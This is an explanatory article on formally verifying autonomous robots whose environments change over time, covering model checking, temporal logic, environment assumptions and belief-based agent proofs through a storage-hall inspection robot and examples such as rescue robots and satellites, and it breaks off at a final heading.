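# Formal verification of autonomous robots in environments that change

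## What does it mean to verify a robot against its environment?

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. Industry has long used it on hardware and software. An autonomous robot is harder to verify because it has a body, chooses its own actions, and is affected by things outside its software, such as floors, people and light. A proof about such a robot has to include a formal description of everything outside the software, called the environment model, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

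Suppose a wheeled robot inspects a storage hall for hazardous material. Engineers prove its software correct before the first patrol. Every night for years, the robot drives along the aisles, photographs the containers and returns to its charging dock. During that time the roof leaks and the floor gets wet, staff move the racks, an electrician changes the lamps, and a new shift pattern brings more people through the hall. By the fifth year, the proof may no longer apply to the conditions the robot works in.

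The example is close to real work. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that uses a small wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout mini, to routinely inspect areas with radioactive material in a nuclear facility. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* lists radiation, chemicals, fire and strong currents among the reasons for using robots instead of people for inspections.

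### The layers of the robot

Engineers usually build such a robot in layers. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) places the hardware, with its sensors and motors, at the bottom. Above it, continuous control keeps the robot on a path and brakes smoothly. At the top, a decision-making component, often called an agent, chooses where to go and what to do when something goes wrong. Sensing software links the bottom to the top by turning camera images and distance readings into percepts, which are discrete facts such as "obstacle ahead" or "battery low".

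This division makes proof feasible. Distances and speeds take infinitely many values, but the agent rarely uses them directly. As Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out, it typically reacts to an alert that some threshold has or has not been reached, so its choices form a discrete space that a computer can search. But Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, note that each layer generally assumes that the lower ones behave correctly. Even a correct proof about the agent therefore does not show that there was an obstacle when the percept reported one, or that the wheels stopped when the agent ordered a stop.

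### Searching every state, or arguing for all of them

In model checking, an engineer writes down the states that the software can be in and the steps between them, and a program called the model checker visits every state that any permitted sequence of inputs can lead to. Suppose the hall robot has four modes (patrolling, waiting, returning, charging) and two percepts, each either present or absent, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. The model checker starts from the initial state, tries every permitted next input, does the same from each state it reaches, and stops when it finds no new states. If it finds a violation on the way, it returns the path that led there as a counterexample.

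A model with two percepts and sixteen states is easy to check, but with twenty percepts it would have over four million states, and each further percept doubles the number. This growth is called state explosion. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) cites a model of a domestic assistant robot for which checking each safety property took about ten gigabytes of memory.

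Instead of searching, theorem proving derives the requirement from stated rules, such as the laws of motion and the robot's braking policy. A person and a proof program work through the steps together, as in a geometry proof. Because the proof can use variables, it can cover every speed and position at once. Theorem proving takes more skill than model checking, but much of the work can be automated. In one proof that a ground robot avoids stationary and moving obstacles, the software carried out 85% of the steps automatically, according to Luckcuck and colleagues. Model checking is still more common. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed, compared with 18 for theorem proving.

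Both methods need a requirement in exact form, and for robots that form is most often temporal logic, ordinary logic with operators for time. Two operators carry most of the weight: □, read "always", means at this moment and every later one, and ◇, read "eventually", means now or at some later moment. A requirement for the hall robot might be

$$\Box\,(\textit{obstacle\_ahead} \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{drive\_forward})$$

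or, in words, "it is always the case that if the percept 'obstacle ahead' is present, the robot is not driving forward". This is a safety property: something bad never happens. Another might be

$$\Box\,(\textit{battery\_low} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{docked})$$

"whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches its dock". This is a liveness property: something good eventually happens.

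The two fail in different ways. A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite path is enough to show it. A liveness violation is an endless run in which the good thing never comes, and a model checker with finitely many states finds one by looking for a loop that the robot can enter and never has to leave. In the hall, nobody can ever observe such a run to its end. A robot with a low battery that has not docked after an hour might still dock in the next minute. (Engineers who want a property they can check on site add a deadline, which turns it into a safety property.)

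Unlike either method, testing involves running the robot, or a simulation of it, in some situations and looking at the result. Azaiez and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof can show the absence of bugs, but usually only in a model. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe that for many complex systems, engineers can formally verify only a model. A proof about ten million situations may therefore leave out wet floors, and a test on a wet floor would then show how the robot behaved in a situation the proof did not cover.

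A formal model of a robot's surroundings may not need much detail. Luckcuck and colleagues report a study in which crude simulations of the surroundings could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in field tests, and they suggest that crude formal models might do about as well. However, the study started from bugs that had already been found, so it doesn't show that a crude model is detailed enough for a proof, which is supposed to exclude bugs that nobody has found.

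### The certificate is a conditional

Write R for the model of the robot, E for the environment model and φ for the requirement. The result of a verification, the certificate, then has the form

$$R \parallel E \models \varphi$$

The bars mean that the two models run together, each reacting to the other, and ⊨ means that every run of the combination satisfies φ. The result applies only to R together with E, so it does not show that R would satisfy φ alone or with a different environment model.

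To get from here to the actual hall takes one more step. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, write it as

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here *m* is the model, *x* is any data used to build it, *w* is the real system, *e* represents the conditions it meets in operation, and *u* is all four together. If the model has the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system has the operational guarantee G. The proof establishes that the model has Ĝ, but it relies on A without establishing it. Where A concerns the world outside the robot, it is an environmental assumption.

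Authors often leave such assumptions vague. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions, which they labelled by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the modelling itself and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though many of the guarantees depend directly on what the sensors deliver. The exact shares depend on the selection of papers and the labelling, but the gap is wide. It matters for a robot in a hall with changing lamps, because lighting can affect what its sensors deliver.

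Ordinary software also has an environment, but a payroll program, for example, receives its inputs through an interface that programmers defined, and it can reject a malformed date. A robot has to deal with whatever physical conditions it meets, such as a wet floor. It also sees only part of its surroundings, and it alters them. For example, people who learn that the robot always stops may start to walk in front of it. Leahy and colleagues contrast the autonomous robot with the assembly-line robot, which works under strictly controlled conditions. The autonomous robot faces what they call "unknown unknowns", especially where the environment changes over time, and nobody can model an aspect of the world that they do not know about.

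Research has only partly addressed this. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some verification work ignored the robot's surroundings and other work assumed they were static and known in advance. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) criticize traditional methods for separating assurance during development from assurance in operation, which produces a safety argument that cannot adapt to later changes. They propose a framework for a system's whole working life, but develop only the design phase in the paper.

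### When the certificate survives a change

Drift is any change in site conditions after engineers have finalized the environment model, whether gradual, sudden or seasonal. For requirements on all runs, which include both formulas above, a certificate still holds after drift as long as the model contains every sequence of events that can happen at the changed site.

$$\mathrm{Sequences}(\text{changed site}) \subseteq \mathrm{Sequences}(E)$$

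By containment, the model E allows the events in every run of the robot in the changed hall, so each of these runs is also a run of R together with E. The certificate covers all runs of R together with E, so every run in the changed hall satisfies φ.

The criterion applies to sequences of events, not just to individual events. A model may include "obstacle ahead" but contain no sequence in which it occurs during docking. The criterion also assumes that the robot has not changed and that R describes it accurately, which may no longer be true after a software update or brake wear. It does not extend to requirements of other forms. "There is some route to every rack" can become false when a site loses possibilities, and "the robot docks in 99% of cases" can become false when familiar events become more frequent. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. If a sequence outside the model occurs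 in the hall, the robot may still behave well, but the certificate does not imply that it will.

A sensible engineer will therefore over-approximate the environment, using a model that allows everything the real environment can do and usually more. The extra behavior lets the model stay valid through some changes. The extreme case is the unrestricted environment model, in which the listed inputs may reach the robot in any combination and any order. But over-approximation may make the model checker report violations that could never occur in the real environment. The problem is worst for liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually: if the model allows a pallet to block the dock forever, no software can guarantee that the robot docks.

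### Four kinds of drift

Suppose staff move a rack. The agent's environment model has no map and specifies only that the percept "obstacle ahead" may appear or disappear at any moment. After the move, the agent receives this percept in other aisles, and it receives it more often when more people are in the hall. The model already includes every such sequence of percepts, so these changes fall within it and the safety formula needs no new proof, although patrols may well take longer.

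A proof about motion control might assume that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, a robot moving at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 0.25 metres at 1 metre per second. If water on the floor halves the deceleration, the distance doubles to 0.5 metres, and a robot that starts to brake 0.4 metres from a person hits them. The proof no longer applies because the deceleration is below its assumed bound, not because the model lacks an event. Engineers can measure the deceleration on the wet floor, lower the bound and try the proof again.

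Now suppose that people in a hurry begin to shove the robot aside by hand. In the model, the robot's position changes only when its wheels turn. Widening a numerical range in the model can't account for shoving, because shoving is a new kind of event that someone has to think of and add.

The new lamps cause the problem that is hardest to notice. Their glare on the concrete keeps the sensing software from recognising some people, so the agent receives "no obstacle" and drives on. The safety formula above still holds on every run, even when the robot is driving towards a person, because it refers only to a percept. If the environment model consists only of percepts, the containment criterion holds too. To prove anything about people, the engineers would have needed a further assumption relating percepts to the world, such as that whenever a person stands within two metres, the corresponding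 percept appears within a fifth of a second. The lamps have made that assumption false.

The four kinds can come together. A single puddle can lengthen the braking distance and reflect the lamps into the camera.

People who run a site rarely have sequences of events to compare. At best they have an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. Leahy and colleagues explain that the term comes from the car industry, where it covers such things as geography, time of day and the kind of road, and they want the idea formalised for other robots. For the hall, it might read "indoors, level concrete floor, lights on". A wet floor meets that description but still breaks the bound in the braking proof. Leahy and colleagues ask for methods that can distinguish a robot that has left its operating envelope from a model that misrepresents the envelope. The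 wet floor is an example of the second problem, so a supervisor who checks every stated condition will find that they all hold.

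## What can be proved if the environment may do anything?

An engineer who cannot predict what will happen at a site can try to prove properties that hold whatever happens there. The unrestricted environment model is the most thorough way to do this, because it still covers a site where the listed inputs only occur in new orders or combinations. However, most proofs that the robot will achieve anything fail under this model. The remaining proofs are about the robot's decisions, and extending them to what physically happens at the site requires further assumptions.

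### Isolating the agent

Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a method for such proofs in *Verifying autonomous systems*. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the details, using rescue robots, satellites and cars as examples.

The method requires a separate component to make the decisions, and this component must be a rational agent, meaning a program with explicit reasons for what it does. The program stores beliefs, goals and plans. Here, the agent believes a statement if its program stores the statement or can derive it from what it stores. A plan is a rule such as "if the goal is to recharge and the dock is free, drive to the dock". An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing through a selected plan. A neural network can also make decisions, but it has no such list of reasons for a model checker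 to look up.

The engineers then list every percept that the rest of the system can pass to the agent. For the satellites, they take the list from the code of the component that turns sensor values into discrete facts. For example, this component reports "thruster broken" or not, depending on the fuel pressure. The model omits everything beyond that component, including the controllers, the thrusters and the orbit. The proof rests on the unstated assumption that the list is complete.

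In place of the outside world, the engineers write a small program that gives the agent a random selection from the list whenever the agent requests percepts. The model checker follows every possible selection, branching again at each draw, so the probabilities of the selections don't matter. The tool, Agent Java PathFinder, checks the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it, which removes one source of error but makes the check slow. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so the selection changes only when the agent acts. Even this model therefore leaves out percepts that change while the agent is deliberating.

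Facts about the world are added only after the model checking, as separate logical statements. Suppose model checking has proved φ for the agent, and someone who knows the motors vouches for ψ. If φ and ψ together imply ξ, then ξ holds for the whole robot.

This separation is useful at a site that changes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster tell engineers to revise the model of the agent if the agent changes, but only the added statements if the engineers learn something new about the environment. If the brakes turn out to be weaker on a wet floor, the engineers have to repeat a deduction, which may take minutes, but can keep the model-checking result, which may have taken hours.

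### From events to beliefs

A model made only of percepts contains no collisions, injuries or empty batteries, so a formula about such events has nothing to refer to. Dennis and colleagues therefore change what they ask for. The safety property "nothing bad ever happens" becomes a property of the agent's beliefs, with **B** for "the agent believes":

$$\Box\,\neg\textit{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\textit{bad}$$

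Similarly, the liveness property ◇*good* becomes ◇**B** *good*, which means that the agent eventually believes something good has happened. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the new safety property as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stronger, because it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula.

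The paraphrase alone would be a poor requirement in any case, since a program that discarded every alarm would satisfy it perfectly. Engineers also need formulas that connect percepts to beliefs and beliefs to choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give one for choices, with **I** for "the agent intends" and *g* for any goal:

$$\mathbf{B}(g \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{bad}) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{I}\,g$$

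If the agent believes that achieving *g* will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend *g*. Such a formula rules out an agent that knowingly chooses the dangerous option, but it does not establish whether the agent's belief is correct.

### Two percepts and a wrong priority

Louise Dennis gives a very small example in a later paper of her own, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. An agent can receive two percepts, "obstacle" and "path". It has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and another to follow the path if it believes there is one. The requirement is that an agent which believes there is an obstacle tries to stop. Each percept can be present or absent, which gives four cases, and whether the requirement holds depends on which plan has priority when both apply.

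| Percepts present | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle only | Stops | Stops |
| Path only | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path |

With the wrong priority, the agent behaves correctly in three cases and drives on in the fourth. Each plan is correct on its own, so a programmer who reads the plans separately will find no fault, and neither will a tester who tries the percepts one at a time. The model checker tries all four cases and returns the fourth as a counterexample. According to Dennis, errors of this type, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong, are typical of what the method finds. In the storage hall, the fourth case would be the usual one, since most obstacles stand in an aisle that the robot is following.

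A tester would probably have found that mistake anyway. The satellite program is better evidence for the method, because its developers had already tested it thoroughly, both in simulation against a "gremlin" that inserted hardware failures and on a physical test rig where people pushed the satellites off course. Model checking still found situations that the program did not handle. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had already aborted the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases. They found another bug when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite always returns to its path. If a message with a new destination arrived during the correction, the agent could end up trying to move to two places at once.

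### How the cases multiply

State explosion gets worse with every step the agent takes, because *n* percepts allow 2ⁿ selections at each step and therefore (2ⁿ)ᵏ sequences over *k* steps. Eight percepts allow 256 selections at each step, and almost 17 million sequences over three steps. The model checker doesn't have to follow every sequence to the end, because many lead to the same state, but the growth is still severe.

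Dennis and colleagues report checks on a single satellite that has to take up the middle position in a line. With two percepts and no possible faults, the check covered 33 states in ten seconds on a laptop. With four percepts and one thruster that could break, it covered 2,890 states in over seven minutes. With eight percepts and three thrusters that could break, it covered 16,609 states in an hour and 18 minutes. The formulas differed between these checks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the percepts. But these models are tiny, and the hall robot would need percepts for people, doors, racks, its battery and its dock to do anything useful.

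The satellite team had to cut the list of inputs to get these results. The percept for the satellite's position could take eight values, but in these checks the agent only ever received "middle". For the theorem that the satellite reaches its position despite a repairable fault, the team let only one thruster break, because they could not construct the model for all three in reasonable time. So an "unrestricted" environment may cover only some of the possible inputs. Dennis and colleagues publish the inputs for every check, so readers can see what they left out. Engineers can also exclude combinations that seem impossible, as in a cruise-control study that ruled out braking and accelerating at once, but the environment model is then restricted.

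### Searching the rubble

A rescue robot illustrates the method. It searches a three-by-three grid of squares for a person buried by an earthquake, and its sensor can detect the person only when both are in the same square. The robot's agent has the goal of leaving the area, which it can reach only if it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It picks an unchecked square and moves to it. If it has no percept of a human there, it marks the square as empty and picks another.

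Dennis and colleagues let the model checker supply the percept "human" or withhold it whenever the agent asks. Under these conditions they prove, with no assumption about the sensor, the motors or the person, that the agent does not give up early:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\textit{can\_leave} \rightarrow (\mathbf{B}\,\textit{found} \vee \mathbf{B}\,\textit{area\_empty})\big)$$

They also prove that the search is complete, at least in the agent's beliefs. If the agent never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares *s* it eventually believes that it is there:

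$$(\Box\,\neg\mathbf{B}\,\textit{human}) \rightarrow \bigwedge_{s}\,\Diamond\,\mathbf{B}\,\textit{at}(s)$$

Neither formula mentions where the person is. To prove that the robot finds them, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- *Correct sensors.* At every moment, the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- *Correct movement.* At every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
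- *A stationary human.* There is one square in which the person is at every moment.

From these it follows that eventually the robot and the person are in the same square and the robot believes it sees a human. Call the person's square *s*. If the robot at some moment believes it sees a human, the two are in the same square, because the sensors are correct. Now suppose that it never believes this. By the formula about the complete search, it eventually believes that it is in *s*, and because its movement is correct, it really is there. The person is there too, since they never leave *s*. But then correct sensors would make the robot believe that it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition. Dennis and colleagues confirmed the theorem for the nine squares with an automatic prover.

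The proof fails if the person can move. Say the robot searches row by row, and the person is in the left square of the middle row. While the robot is in the top right corner, the person crawls up into the top left corner, which the robot has already checked. The robot goes through the remaining six squares, finds nobody, believes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors worked correctly throughout, and both formulas about the agent hold on this run. In the proof, the step that breaks is the one that puts the robot and the person in *s* at the same time. Without the assumption of a stationary human, all that follows is that each of them is in *s* at some time:

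$$\Diamond\,\textit{at}(\textit{robot}, s) \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{at}(\textit{human}, s) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\,\big(\textit{at}(\textit{robot}, s) \wedge \textit{at}(\textit{human}, s)\big)$$

The proof depends on the assumption about movement more than one might expect. In the program that Dennis and colleagues print, the agent adds the belief that it is in the next square just before it orders the motors to go there. The model checker can therefore prove that the agent eventually believes it has been everywhere, even if the robot's wheels are spinning in one corner of the rubble. The formula about the complete search is true of that robot, even though it may never reach the person under the rubble.

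The method shows which assumptions each conclusion depends on. Engineers who learn that survivors at a new site may be able to crawl can remove one assumption and see that "the robot finds the person" no longer follows, while the results about the agent still hold. If the assumption had been hidden in the code of a simulated earthquake, they might not have known it was there. But adding even one square to the search area requires a new run of the model checker, because the squares are part of what the agent stores and the checker covered exactly nine.

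### Why one environment can stand for all of them

The model checker examines a single random environment, yet the result is supposed to hold at every site that delivers the same percepts. The justification comes from the theory of module checking. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* explains the theory with a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches on request, and whose environment is an endless line of hungry people. The machine is an open system because its behavior depends on what those people ask for, whereas a closed system's behavior depends only on its own state. Module checking determines whether an open system satisfies a requirement in every possible environment, except those that bring it to a complete standstill.

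A requirement on all runs needs to be checked in only one of the infinitely many environments, the maximal one. An environment can block some of the choices that the machine leaves open. For example, if everyone in line only likes cheese, the machine never serves ham. The maximal environment blocks nothing, so its runs include those of every other environment. A requirement that holds on all its runs therefore holds in every environment. The same containment argument is used to determine whether a certificate remains valid after drift. The agent's maximal environment is the program that can give it any selection of percepts.

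The shortcut doesn't work for requirements that something be possible. "The machine can always eventually serve ham" is true in the maximal environment but false if nobody in the line likes ham. "There is some route to every rack" has the same form. To prove such a requirement for every environment, an algorithm has to consider every way the environment could restrict the robot.

Checking a requirement against every possible environment, known as module checking, can take much more computation than ordinary model checking. *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) shows that the two problems are the same for requirements in linear temporal logic, the kind written with only □ and ◇. For CTL, a logic that can also state that some run exists, the paper proves that module checking is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time of any algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. For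 the richer logic CTL*, the growth is doubly exponential. The paper also finds that existing model checkers already give correct answers, or need only small changes, for common forms such as "possibly" and "always possibly".

Kupferman and Vardi also consider the case where some of the system's variables are hidden from the environment, as they are with most robots. People in the hall cannot see the robot's current plan, for example, so they have to behave the same way in any two situations that look alike to them. An algorithm that respects this limit needs time exponential in the size of the system as well as the formula, and Kupferman and Vardi call the problem "rather intractable". For requirements on all runs, the limit makes no difference, because the maximal environment already includes every run such people could cause. This is a good reason to write requirements in that form where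 possible.

### Why liveness usually fails

The requirement "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches its dock" applies to all runs, so one check against the maximal environment, which may do anything, decides whether it holds. The check will almost certainly fail, because a single run can refute the requirement and the maximal environment includes one in which the percept "docked" never arrives, as when a pallet blocks the dock forever.

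The satellite has this problem too. Fisher, Dennis and Webster cannot prove that it always believes it is on its path without assuming that nothing ever knocks it off. They prove instead that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it eventually forms the intention to return. The rescue scenario has a second robot, which lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Nobody can prove that this robot will ever believe the person is clear, since the report may never come. But the model checker confirmed that once the robot believes there is a human at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. These liveness properties hold in an unrestricted environment because their proofs assume only that the agent's program keeps running.

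To get more, the engineers have to assume that the world cooperates. In the satellite study Dennis and colleagues state two such assumptions. Whenever the agent asks for a plan to reach a position, it eventually believes that it has one; and whenever it executes a plan, it eventually believes that it has arrived. The theorem then reads

$$(\textit{planning\_succeeds} \wedge \textit{execution\_succeeds}) \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathbf{B}\,\textit{maintaining}(\textit{middle})$$

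Adding an assumption about the environment here requires no new theory. Kupferman and Vardi note that checking a system under an assumption amounts to checking the formula "assumption implies requirement" in every environment. In their example of a sandwich machine, a helpful assumption may be that the machine is in a vegetarian village.

Such a theorem is weak because the word "whenever" makes its assumption about execution cover every attempt. If the satellite fails to arrive even once, the assumption is false and the theorem no longer guarantees anything, not even that the next attempt will succeed. Dennis and colleagues concede that probably nobody can guarantee that plans always succeed.

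Engineers can also weaken the requirement to allow for failure. If the satellite's thrusters may have faults that it cannot repair, Fisher, Dennis and Webster can still prove that eventually the agent either always believes it is on its path or believes it has informed ground control of a problem. The hall robot's equivalent requirement would be "the robot eventually docks or calls for help". That is probably closer to what the people who run the hall need, because it still covers the night when the dock is blocked.

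### Should a robot be judged by its choices?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that an agent's choices are the right thing to verify, so they see the move from events to beliefs as more than a workaround. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have. They also write that we consider a person to behave safely if that person has taken all the available information into account and competently made the safest decision they could. Safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine this assumption further. With a rational agent in place of the pilot, engineers can check the assumption instead of taking it on trust.

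They also want to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. They call an agent "innocent" if it causes danger because its beliefs were inaccurate. An agent that knew of the danger and went ahead is more serious, because few safeguards would protect people from it. Verifying an agent's beliefs and choices lets engineers tell the two cases apart, which a formula about collisions alone could not do.

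The obvious objection is that a robot's actions can harm people whatever the robot believed. If the glare of the new lamps hides a person from the camera and the robot hits them, the injury is just as serious even if a proof shows that the agent believed the aisle was clear. The comparison with people also supports this objection. Pilots must pass an eyesight test to get a licence, however good their intentions, and most of us would blame a driver who set off with ice on the windscreen. Taking care to have accurate beliefs is part of competence, but an agent can pass a check of its choices without taking that care. For example, the rescue agent treats the absence of a percept as proof that a square is empty, which is reckless if people may be lying under rubble that blocks the sensor.

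Fisher, Dennis and Webster have a reply to this objection, because they never treat checking the agent's choices as the whole of verification. They divide the question of whether a system is correct into two analyses: whether the agent makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. The rescue theorem combines the results to reach a conclusion about the actual person in the rubble, provided that the agent chooses correctly, its beliefs are accurate, its motors work and the person stays put. The objection therefore refutes any claim that a proof about choices is a proof of safety, but does not refute the method itself.

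The article covers only the agent's choices and leaves the accuracy of its beliefs to other work, which Dennis and colleagues expect may need more complex techniques. New lamps in the hall make the beliefs less accurate but don't affect the proof about choices. Dennis and colleagues hope to add probabilities, so that a theorem could show, for example, that if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent would never come to believe that it is in a bad state. Even that theorem would be about what the agent believes, and the 98% for the sensors would have to be measured under the lamps that are actually in the hall.

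## What does an unrestricted environment model still assume?

An unrestricted environment model allows everything that its vocabulary can express. For the hall robot's agent, this means any combination of the listed percepts. A burst water pipe is not in the model unless it makes one of these percepts appear or disappear.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks methods of modelling the world by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 5, the highest, engineers use no world model and prove the requirement for every possible world. An unrestricted model of percepts resembles level 5, but a proof that uses it covers every sequence of listed inputs, which is much less than every possible world. The proof and any conclusions engineers draw from it about the hall still depend on at least six assumptions.

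### What the model checker holds fixed

Engineers fix the list of percepts before the check. Suppose people in the hall later start shoving the robot aside, and no percept reports a shove. The proof about the agent's choices still holds, because the model already allows the resulting percepts in any order. But no theorem describes how the agent reacts to a shove, because the agent can't distinguish a shove from any other event that produces the same percepts. If the engineers fit a tilt sensor and add the percept "pushed", the old proof no longer applies. The agent could now receive twice as many combinations of percepts at each step, and its new plan for "pushed" might take priority over its plan to stop.

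The list also has no entry for "unknown". The rescue agent treats a missing percept as proof that a square is empty. The hall robot may have the same problem, since a dead camera and an empty aisle may both result in no "obstacle ahead" percept. Engineers can add a percept for camera failure, but it will only cover failures they have thought of and can detect.

Engineers must also make an assumption about when percepts can change. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is already a way of modelling the real world, and they defend it because engineers can state it openly. Suppose that in the model of the hall, as in the satellite study, percepts change only when the agent acts. The agent sees a clear path and selects its plan to follow the aisle. Before it carries out the plan, a person steps out and "obstacle ahead" appears, but the agent still orders the motors to drive, which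 violates the safety formula. The model checker never tried this run because percepts in its model could not change between the choice and the action. Such timing may be rare in a quiet hall, but busier shifts make it more likely. Engineers can instead let percepts change at every step of the program, but the checker then has many more states to visit.

The model also has a fixed size. Suppose the hall has twelve aisles, and the engineers prove that the agent eventually believes it has visited every aisle if nothing interrupts its patrol. In Dennis and colleagues' requirements language, "every" is an abbreviation, so the model checker would receive a formula with twelve parts, one for each aisle. Staff then move the racks and create a thirteenth aisle. If nobody updates the robot's map, all twelve parts remain true on every uninterrupted patrol, and the robot never inspects the new aisle.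 If somebody updates the map, the engineers have to run the model checker again, as they would for an extra square in the rescue robot's search area.

The proof also assumes that the agent's program behaves the same way on the robot's hardware as it does in the model checker. The model checker runs the program on a special virtual machine, a software layer that can go back and try a different input. The robot runs it on an ordinary virtual machine, on a small computer that may be near radioactive material, and radiation can flip bits in memory. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

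Wear can be just as serious. A robot may measure distance by counting wheel turns. If its tyres wear down from 20 to 19 centimetres in diameter, it covers only 95 metres for every 100 it counts. The agent then chooses correctly given its beliefs, but photographs the wrong container.

### The world and the machine

The two remaining assumptions are that each percept keeps its meaning and that the requirement still describes what people want. They are easier to see with a distinction from requirements engineering, the study of how to state what a system should do. In the 1990s David Parnas, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated statements about the world from statements about what crosses the boundary between the world and the machine. In Zave and Jackson's version, the requirement is about the world, and the specification is about events at the boundary. Engineers need knowledge of the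 world to get from one to the other:

$$\text{specification} \wedge \text{knowledge of the world} \Rightarrow \text{requirement}$$

In the hall, the requirement might be that the robot never hits a person. The specification is that the agent never orders "drive forward" while it has the percept "obstacle ahead". Proving the requirement also takes knowledge of the world, including that the percept appears whenever a person is within two metres and that the robot can stop within that distance. The unrestricted proof establishes the specification without either fact, so it cannot establish the requirement.

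Parnas's version divides the path from the world to the robot's behavior into steps. Applied to the hall, it looks like this:

$$\text{distance to a person} \xrightarrow{\ \text{sensing}\ } \text{percept} \xrightarrow{\ \text{agent}\ } \text{motor command} \xrightarrow{\ \text{motors, floor}\ } \text{speed}$$

The requirement relates the robot's speed to its distance from the person. The unrestricted proof covers only the step from percept to command. It doesn't cover how sensing turns the distance into a percept, or how the motors and the floor turn the command into a speed. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same limit for AI systems in general, where engineers without a world model can verify how outputs depend on inputs but not what outcomes follow.

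The new lamps make sensing fail when their glare hides a person from the camera. A percept can also stop meaning what the engineers assumed, even when its sensor works correctly. Suppose "battery low" appears at 20% charge and a full battery lasts for 1,000 metres, so the robot has 200 metres left. That was enough when the dock was never more than 150 metres away, but after staff move the racks, the route back from the far corner is 250 metres. The agent still forms the intention to return every time the percept appears, as the engineers proved, but from that corner the robot stops 50 metres short of the dock.

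Even if every arrow works, the requirement can go out of date. Suppose the site managers make one of the aisles an escape route. During a fire alarm, people run towards the robot, and it stops, as its safety formula requires, and blocks the aisle. Leahy and colleagues note that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that "reasonable" is very difficult to write down as a set of requirements. They add that an autonomous robot affects many new groups of people, from users to bystanders to regulators. The people who need the escape route may never have been asked what the robot should do.

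Stopping for obstacles was only a proxy for not endangering people. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can diverge from what people care about when a powerful system optimises for them. The hall robot doesn't optimise for anything, but the new escape route also creates a gap between stopping for obstacles and not endangering people.

### Which changes break which assumptions

The table compares the six assumptions with the four kinds of drift from the hall.

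| Assumption | Racks moved, more people | Wet floor | Shoving | New lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list of percepts | Holds | Holds | Holds, but no percept reports a shove | Holds |
| Percepts change only at modelled times | More likely to fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail if percepts flicker |
| Same number of aisles | Fails if staff add an aisle | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Hardware works as before | Holds | Fails for the brakes | Can fail if a shove bends a sensor mount | Holds |
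| Percepts keep their meaning | "Battery low" can come too late | Position is wrong if wheels slip | Position is wrong after a shove | "Obstacle ahead" can be missing |
| Requirement is still what people want | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

In the last row, moving the racks can create the escape route, a robot that patrols every aisle when the floor is wet may spread contaminated water through the hall, and people may be shoving the robot because it stands still when they want it to make way.

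The proof that the agent never orders "drive forward" while it has "obstacle ahead" depends only on the list, the timing, the size of the model and a working computer. It still holds on the wet floor as long as the computer stays dry. It also holds under the lamps, and when the robot is shoved without being damaged, unless a percept changes while the agent is deliberating. It holds for most rearrangements of the racks, but not for one that changes the map the agent stores.

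### What engineers write down

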